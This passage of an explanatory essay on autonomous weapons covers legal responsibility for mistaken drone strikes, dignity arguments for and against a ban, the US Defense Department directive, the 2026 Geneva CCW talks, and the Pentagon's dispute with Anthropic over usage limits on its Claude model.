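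**Intent.** The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events, which the court's judges have read as near-certainty. The colonel meant to hit army trucks, and a 5 percent chance of a wrong attack is far from certain. If she launches a hundred such drones, the chance of at least one wrong attack exceeds 99 percent. But when the target is military, knowing that civilians will die is not enough for a conviction. Prosecutors must show that she knew the harm would be clearly excessive, as they would if she had ordered a hundred artillery strikes.

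The outcome changes if the colonel knew that bakers and farmers used the road and that the software could not tell their trucks from the army's. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College, say that using such a weapon where civilians and fighters mix is the war crime of indiscriminate attack. The Rome Statute does not list that crime separately, though judges may treat an attack that disregards civilians as an attack on them. The hardest case is the one in between, where the colonel should have checked the road but did not. Her own army can discipline her for neglecting her duty, but an international conviction is unlikely.

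**Command responsibility.** A commander is also criminally liable if she knew or should have known that her subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine doesn't cover the careless colonel, though its lower standard seems to suit the case, because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime. A drone cannot commit one, and no human subordinate did. The doctrine would apply if a lieutenant had deliberately set the drone to attack every vehicle. Schmitt and Thurnher say that a superior who should have known about such programming and did nothing would be liable.

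**State responsibility.** A state answers for what its armed forces do, so the colonel's country is responsible for an unlawful strike even if a machine carried it out, and nobody has to prove criminal intent. If the colonel took every feasible precaution, the strike was a lawful mistake and the state owes the baker's family nothing. Even with a good claim, the family would usually need its own government to pursue the case. In 1996, eight years after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the Iranian victims' families, without admitting liability.

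**The maker.** Schmitt and Thurnher call it "spurious" to suggest that designers risk prosecution for war crimes, unless they built the weapon to commit them. A civil claim for a defective product looks more promising, but an American appeals court rejected one in 1992, brought by relatives of the airliner's passengers against the companies behind the Aegis system, because the ship had been in combat. The German research institute GIGA (2026) finds that debates on regulation largely ignore makers' liability. This omission is serious because the company may be the only party that knows why the software mistook a baker's truck for an army truck.

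*Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law* (Akkus, 2020), a doctoral thesis, reviews these forms of responsibility and finds it impracticable to repair them by means such as splitting responsibility or stretching command responsibility to cover machines. It concludes that a weapon should be unable to select a target or attack without human input. That would solve the problem by abolishing autonomous weapons. A less drastic reform would be strict liability, under which the state pays whenever its weapon kills a civilian by mistake, whoever was at fault. No one would go to prison, but the baker's family would get an explanation and some money, and the army would have a financial reason to launch fewer drones.

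### When nobody saw the attack

Schmitt and Thurnher reject the idea of a responsibility gap. A person must decide how to program the weapon and when to launch it, so a human is still responsible when no person takes part in a particular engagement. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks autonomy removes responsibility. A colonel who knows she cannot correct the drone after launch has more reason to be careful beforehand.

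Castellanos-Jankiewicz objected in November 2026 that this answer fails when jamming cuts the weapon off and nobody observes what it does. Liability can then rest only on decisions made before launch, when nobody had seen the actual target. Nobody can verify afterwards what the drone detected. A commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably during such a flight is unlikely to face prosecution.

This objection combines two problems, unforeseeable deaths and lost evidence. If the death really was unforeseeable, the colonel should not go to prison, and a video link would not change that. The loss of evidence is more worrying, because without it a reckless colonel can seem merely unlucky. Investigators who find only a burnt truck cannot tell whether the software misread a good image, the drone left its area, or somebody set the wrong area.

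Armies can prevent much of this. They can keep a record, outside the launching unit's control, of the software version, the area, the time limit, the target list and the intelligence the colonel consulted. That record would survive the loss of the drone. Wreckage can help too, as it did after the Zaporizhzhia strike, though the enemy usually ends up with it. None of this works unless the army keeps honest records and lets somebody independent read them.

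GIGA distinguishes software whose training ends before use from software that keeps learning during operations. The second kind creates a further difficulty, because lawyers' approval means little if the weapon behaves differently a month later. The colonel would also no longer understand what she was launching, so an attack might not trace back to anyone who understood the weapon. The simplest remedy is to ban weapons from updating themselves in the field and to test every new version before release.

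### Killing without judgement

Suppose instead that the drone kills its intended target, an enemy soldier whom a rifleman could lawfully have killed. Heyns thinks the killing still wrongs the soldier if no person considered whether it was necessary.

One reason is that whoever programs or activates the weapon decides in advance and in the abstract to kill. Heyns compares this to a law that makes the death penalty mandatory for everyone who meets certain criteria. Human rights bodies object to such laws even where they tolerate the death penalty itself. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court likewise struck down a law that would have let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because it violated the passengers' dignity.

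A person may also hold back when the law would allow an attack. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a crippled American bomber and escorted it to safety instead of shooting it down. Such mercy is rare, but Heyns thinks it matters that soldiers can hope for it. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whose view Heyns adopts, argues that people have the authority to kill only if they apply their minds to the decision, so they cannot delegate that authority to a machine. Human Rights Watch adds that targeting algorithms dehumanise people by reducing them to data points.

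Heyns accepts that a ban might lead to more deaths if machines became better than soldiers at choosing targets. He would ban the machines anyway, just as he would ban torture even if it sometimes saved lives.

### Shells and mines don't understand life either

Artillery shells and mines cannot grasp what a life is. Sparrow states the difficulty fairly in *Robots and respect*. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away almost never knows who is there, and a mine kills whoever triggers it. If a commander can use these weapons and still respect the enemy's humanity, it is unclear why a drone should be different. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) concludes that the moral difference is an illusion.

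The best reply is that nobody relies on a shell to judge anything. A person chose where and when to fire it, and could have decided not to. When a drone searches for people, a software match replaces that decision, and nobody considers the particular people being attacked. Mines have the same fault, but they are a poor standard for acceptable conduct, since most states have banned the kind that targets people. The dignity argument should therefore depend on whether a person who understands what a life is has made the judgement, not on what the machine understands.

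Stated this way, the argument allows for degrees. A commander who sends a drone for ten minutes to a trench that holds only enemy troops has considered those troops about as carefully as a gunner who shells it, but a commander who sends the drone to search a valley for six hours has not considered its targets as carefully. The argument is strongest against long searches over large areas, which are also the most dangerous for civilians.

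Sparrow bases his reply instead on what a way of killing expresses. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead soldier no pain, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt, and social convention partly determines what counts as contempt. Sparrow takes public revulsion at killer robots as evidence that their use would express contempt too. But the nine-country Ipsos survey found too little revulsion to support this argument, at least towards an autonomous defence system. Conventions can also change once people get used to a weapon. Sparrow concedes that an argument from convention is much weaker than critics of these weapons might prefer, but he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty.

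Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, supports a ban but advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone, because the word has several meanings and other weapons also violate it. This advice is sensible, especially if protecting dignity could mean losing more lives. Heyns's comparison with torture is imperfect because a ban on torture spares the prisoner, while a ban on autonomous drones may leave the enemy soldier to die from a shell that also kills a family next door. If Arkin were right that machines would spare many more civilians, it would be hard to tell the relatives of civilians killed under a ban that the manner of a soldier's death mattered more. But nobody has shown that weapons that hunt people would spare many more civilians, and where a communications link works, an operator can use the same software and still decide whether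 to attack.

### All autonomous weapons, or only those aimed at people?

Some of these objections apply to a drone that hunts unoccupied radars, while others depend on the target being a person.

| Objection | Drone that hunts radars | Drone that hunts people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers for a wrongful death | Applies, but such deaths are rare away from civilians | Applies |
| Nobody can check what the weapon detected | Applies | Applies, and a mistake is more likely |
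| Machines may start or widen a war | Applies | Applies |
| The weapon cannot recognise surrender or wounds | Rarely matters | Could matter for any target |
| No person judged whether to kill this person | Applies only to people nearby | Applies to every target |

An autonomous weapon can risk starting a war without killing anyone. A drone that wrecks an empty radar station can provoke retaliation, just as one that kills the station's crew can. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* notes that arguments for a ban are not generally limited to lethal systems, since threats to peace and stability count too. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* separates such strategic concerns from military and ethical ones and puts human dignity first. Human dignity gives the campaign for a ban a clear moral message, but it is a weak reason to ban a drone that attacks unoccupied equipment.

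Crewed targets are harder to classify as objects or people. A warship is an object with perhaps 200 people inside it, and Sparrow points out that a ship sinking with its guns destroyed may look much like a working one on radar. Heyns extends the dignity argument even to bystanders who die incidentally. Applied strictly, the argument would rule out a torpedo mine in deep water, because nobody considers the particular submarine crew it kills. Heyns avoids this result by accepting that people can exercise control early, for example by choosing terrain without civilians.

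Heyns also describes a case in which a machine that targets a person might be acceptable. A military commander is inside a building with several civilians, and an attacker could either bomb the building or send in a small weapon that identifies and kills only the commander. Heyns thinks a person could keep meaningful control of that weapon, because somebody has chosen the individual target, the space is confined and the strike follows soon after launch. A drone sent after anyone who resembles a fighter is different. He would still give up the small weapon if the risk of misuse elsewhere were too high, just as he thinks it is right to give up anti-personnel mines.

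## What limits do states and companies set today?

No treaty covers autonomous weapons as a class. The law of war applies to them as it does to any weapon, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines. The other limits now in force are rules that governments and companies have set for themselves and can change.

### What the US directive requires

The best-known national rules are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

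The armed services must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The tests must give enough confidence that the weapon will complete its attack within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or prompt an operator for further input. For example, a drone sent to hunt radars for half an hour should stop when that time is up unless an operator extends the time.

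Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The first approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. A substantial change in the software, the setting or the type of target can mean that a weapon must go through both reviews again. A drone approved for hunting tanks in a desert would probably need new approval to hunt trucks near a town.

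Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend bases, crewed ships or other vehicles against incoming objects. The exemption for supervised weapons applies only when they target equipment, so a weapon that selects and attacks people needs senior approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

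The directive bans nothing outright. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for it, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The directive also sets no maximum error rate, no minimum time for an operator to decide and no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise. The reviewing officials decide what counts as "appropriate". The directive does not cover software that only recommends targets, such as Maven.

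### Has the directive changed since 2023?

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026, in a national security memorandum known as NSPM-11. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the memorandum as ordering a sweeping revision of the previous administration's guardrails on military AI.

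A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask whether anyone had properly studied the risks. Besides friendly fire and harm to civilians, he raised the less familiar danger that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing people in an allied country, so that the ally closes its bases or airspace to American forces. That danger would give even an army that cares only about its own power a reason to test carefully.

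The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No revised directive has become public, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force. The Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, so legislators could learn of a new version before the public does. Tan argued in July that the directive needed tighter definitions, not a complete rewrite.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that officials had set a timetable for a new command Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

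### Why governments disagree

**The United States** opposes a binding standard of human control. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) identifies three arguments that recur in American statements in Geneva. The first is that existing law already requires human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precautions. The second is that a fixed standard would put armies at a disadvantage if their enemies ignored it. The third is that people remain accountable in any case, because they set the mission and approve the weapon. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

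The United States is right that one threshold can't suit every weapon. A system shooting down drones over a base may need less live supervision than a loitering munition in a city. But a treaty could allow for that, and the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is an attempt to do so. The argument about enemies is harder to answer, since a treaty binds only the states that join it. It would be more persuasive if the United States were not also helping to prevent a treaty that could bind those enemies.

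**Russia** also argues that existing law is enough, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to Jurist. If Ukrainian investigators are right about the drones used in Zaporizhzhia, Russia has another reason to resist a treaty, because it already uses weapons that the treaty might forbid.

**China** has proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Its 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks lists five characteristics of such a weapon: it is lethal, no person controls it at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions or targets, and it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover almost nothing. It would not cover even the drones in the reported test near Bakhmut, because nothing suggests that they learned as they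 flew. China says other autonomous weapons can be acceptable if people can suspend them and they comply with the law of war. China can therefore support a ban without giving up any weapon it is known to possess.

**The states that want a treaty**, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, argue that the drafters of the law of war did not have automated targeting in mind. Counts of these states vary with the question asked. Over 70 states backed a binding standard of human control in March 2026. In November, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, gave a higher count, but Jurist explains that the 98 include states merely "open to" negotiating.

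**Ukraine** has reasons both to want and to fear rules on autonomous weapons. Its civilians died at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, but it is short of soldiers, Russian jamming cuts the links to its drones, and officials have discussed loosening its own ban on drones that make the final decision to attack people. A treaty that banned only autonomous weapons aimed at people would let Ukraine keep most of what it uses, including piloted drones, drones that home on a chosen vehicle, and automatic interceptors. It is less certain that Ukraine would comply with such a treaty under pressure. In 2025 it announced that it was suspending its obligations under the mine ban treaty, though other members dispute that this is legal.

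### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC's proposal, which dates from 2021, has two parts. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and it would ban those that target people. All others would have to stay within limits:

- The targets should be things that are military by nature, such as tanks or warships, and not things that armies sometimes borrow, such as trucks.
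- The user should limit how long the weapon operates, over what area, and how many attacks it can make.
- The weapon should operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A person should supervise it and be able to step in and switch it off in time.

Limits on area, time and the presence of civilians reduce the danger even if the software doesn't improve. The ban on targeting people also means courts don't have to decide for each attack whether a machine could have recognised a surrender.

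If a treaty applied the limit on places with civilians literally, it would rule out some weapons that protect civilians. An automatic gun that shoots down attack drones over Kyiv, for example, operates above the some three million people it protects. The ICRC offers the limit only as an example of a possible rule, which leaves room for an exception for weapons that intercept incoming missiles and drones. A supervision requirement would be similarly hard to meet for weapons that must keep working when their communications are jammed. A torpedo mine in deep water also has no supervisor, although it endangers few civilians.

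The 2025 drafts by government experts meeting in Geneva resembled the Red Cross proposal in structure. States would not use weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, and would control the rest through measures such as limits on targets, area and time. But the drafts started from what the law already forbids, so they contained no separate ban on targeting people. If a commander wanted to send a drone to hunt soldiers in a trench where no civilians live, the Red Cross rule would forbid it. Under the experts' approach, the attack could be lawful if the commander had exercised enough judgement beforehand and the weapon could spare the wounded.

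The experts adopted their report in September 2026. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls it "heavily watered-down" and blames those two governments. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but the American refusal in March to accept even the word "control" supports this account.

### How the Geneva conference ended

The report went to the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members add binding protocols on particular weapons. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) reports that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed 15 days of negotiation in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, ending in a draft protocol. The seven leading states wanted 25 days and a finished draft within one year.

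Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November 2026. A clear majority supported Schialer's timetable, but by Thursday evening the draft offered alternatives to two key terms: "consider and formulate" for "negotiate", and "instrument" for "protocol". The wording mattered because a protocol is a treaty, while an instrument can be a list of voluntary guidelines.

On Friday night the majority made a series of concessions. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the draft contained neither phrase. The meeting ended just before five on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty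 Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which cites The Guardian.

The 128 parties agreed that the experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the parties had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

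The Swiss have a point, since the experts now have a mandate to produce something. But opponents of a treaty can still block the text while the experts are drafting it, and then block its adoption as a protocol.

### The consensus rule and the ways around it

The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision by objecting. Its last protocol, adopted in 2003, covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war. The Guardian's statement that the CCW has made no new law on weapons for 30 years is fair if that protocol is excluded.

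Russia and the United States could decline to join a treaty on autonomous weapons, but they still have something to gain from blocking one, because treaties also affect states that don't join. Allies that have joined may refuse to take part in operations with the forbidden weapons, companies may stop making them, and using them becomes more embarrassing.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). When CCW talks failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, and they finished it the next year. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which produced a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

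States can also pursue a treaty through the United Nations General Assembly, which decides by vote. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade in 2013, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days. On 29 October 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against the resolution, while China and Ukraine did not.

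The 163 states in that vote may not all join a treaty written outside the CCW, because the resolution only asked the CCW to act and committed no state to anything. A treaty without the main military powers would restrain the states least likely to build these weapons first. It could still influence the others over time, as the mine ban did for many years, although Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have now left the mine ban for fear of Russia. Supporters face a choice between a strong text that the main users ignore and a weak one that they might accept, and after November even the weak one is uncertain.

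### Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies can set limits faster than governments because they decide what to sell and on what terms. This led to a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude model was part of Maven.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, which shut the company out of the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic lost a 200 million dollar contract, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*.

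Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons partly because it considers AI not yet reliable enough for them, whereas it opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

The Pentagon argued that a supplier with its own rules might fail it during an operation. It cited Anthropic's ability to change the model, and an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch" and suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. An army needs to know in advance what its software will not do, but a restriction written into a contract is easier to plan around than an undisclosed one.

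Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. She also blocked a government-wide ban on the company and an order forbidding military contractors to deal with it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two to one. The majority held that the law applies even to a company with good motives, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought Congress was targeting sabotage and deception, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

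On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* predicted, based on three major cases since 2018, that it would probably grant the request. Claude remains excluded under the second designation.

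OpenAI now supplies the Pentagon and has reached an agreement with it that, according to the Lieber Institute, refers to existing policy requirements for human control. If that is the agreement's only limit on weapons, it adds little to what Pentagon policy already requires. The limit may also weaken if the Pentagon relaxes its policy, unless the contract fixes which version applies.

The June memorandum bars companies from disabling models that the military has already deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). This weakens every supplier's position, because a company that wants limits must set them before the sale, through the contract or the model's training, and risk losing the business.

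Refusals by makers of language models also leave much of the danger unaddressed. The developers of the Zaporizhzhia drone needed only a cheap computer and software that recognises fuel tanks, so no chatbot company could have stopped them. Company limits matter more for agents that sift intelligence and plan attacks, because few firms can build the best ones.

### Do these limits reach occupation and policing?

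Most of them stop at weapons, but an occupying army controls people largely by other means.

| Limit | Weapon that selects people by itself in an occupied town | Remotely operated gun | Face recognition at a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Allowed after senior review | No senior review | Not covered |
| Red Cross proposal | Banned | Not covered | Not covered |
| Geneva mandate | Undecided | Not covered | Not covered |
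| Anthropic's two prohibitions | Banned if lethal | Not covered | Only mass surveillance of Americans |

The US directive also covers non-lethal force. A turret that selected people to hit with tear gas on its own would need the same senior approval as an armed drone. The Geneva experts have a mandate on *lethal* autonomous weapons, so they could leave such a turret out. Anthropic's rule on surveillance protects Americans, so it would not cover people in a foreign town occupied by American troops. None of the four limits would stop software from recommending whom to detain.

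The Pentagon's directive does not bind police departments. The CCW applies to armed conflict, including occupation, but its text excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A government could therefore sign a strict CCW protocol and still buy autonomous weapons for its police. Human rights law would apply to the use of those weapons, but only a national law or a separate treaty could ban police from deploying them.

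### Could anyone check?

Limits on autonomous weapons are hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos and test a factory for traces of nerve gas, but an autonomous weapon may differ from a permitted drone only in its software, which a technician can replace soon after an inspection. Armies also have a good reason to keep the code secret, because enemies who saw it could learn to fool the weapon.

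Breaking some limits leaves more evidence than breaking others. Under a ban on targeting people, a list of target types like the one Ukrainian officials reported from Zaporizhzhia would be incriminating if it included people, though encryption would hide it. Limits on time or area are harder to check because a burnt drone seldom shows what its commander ordered.

States could agree to keep records that outsiders can check later. Before using a weapon, an army could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The fingerprint reveals nothing about how the software works. After a suspicious attack, investigators could ask for the program, confirm that it matches the fingerprint, and test it. This would expose an army that rewrote its software to hide a mistake. It would not prove that the drone was running the registered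 version, unless somebody recovered the drone's memory intact.

Even the limits that a government sets for itself are difficult to check. The Pentagon does not publish which weapons have passed senior review, though Congress has required yearly reports on the lethal ones. A company can hardly inspect what happens on a classified network. An Anthropic executive had to ask a contractor how the military had used Claude, and the Pentagon then cited the question as a reason to distrust the company.

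A treaty can be useful even when verification is weak. The mine ban relies mainly on states' own reports, and most members have destroyed their stockpiles. But mines are easier to count than software, and a state gains little by hiding a few of them. The 1972 convention against biological weapons is a more worrying precedent. It has no inspectors, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. A ban on autonomous weapons would be most vulnerable to such cheating in a war with heavy jamming, when a software update could turn thousands of permitted drones into forbidden ones overnight.
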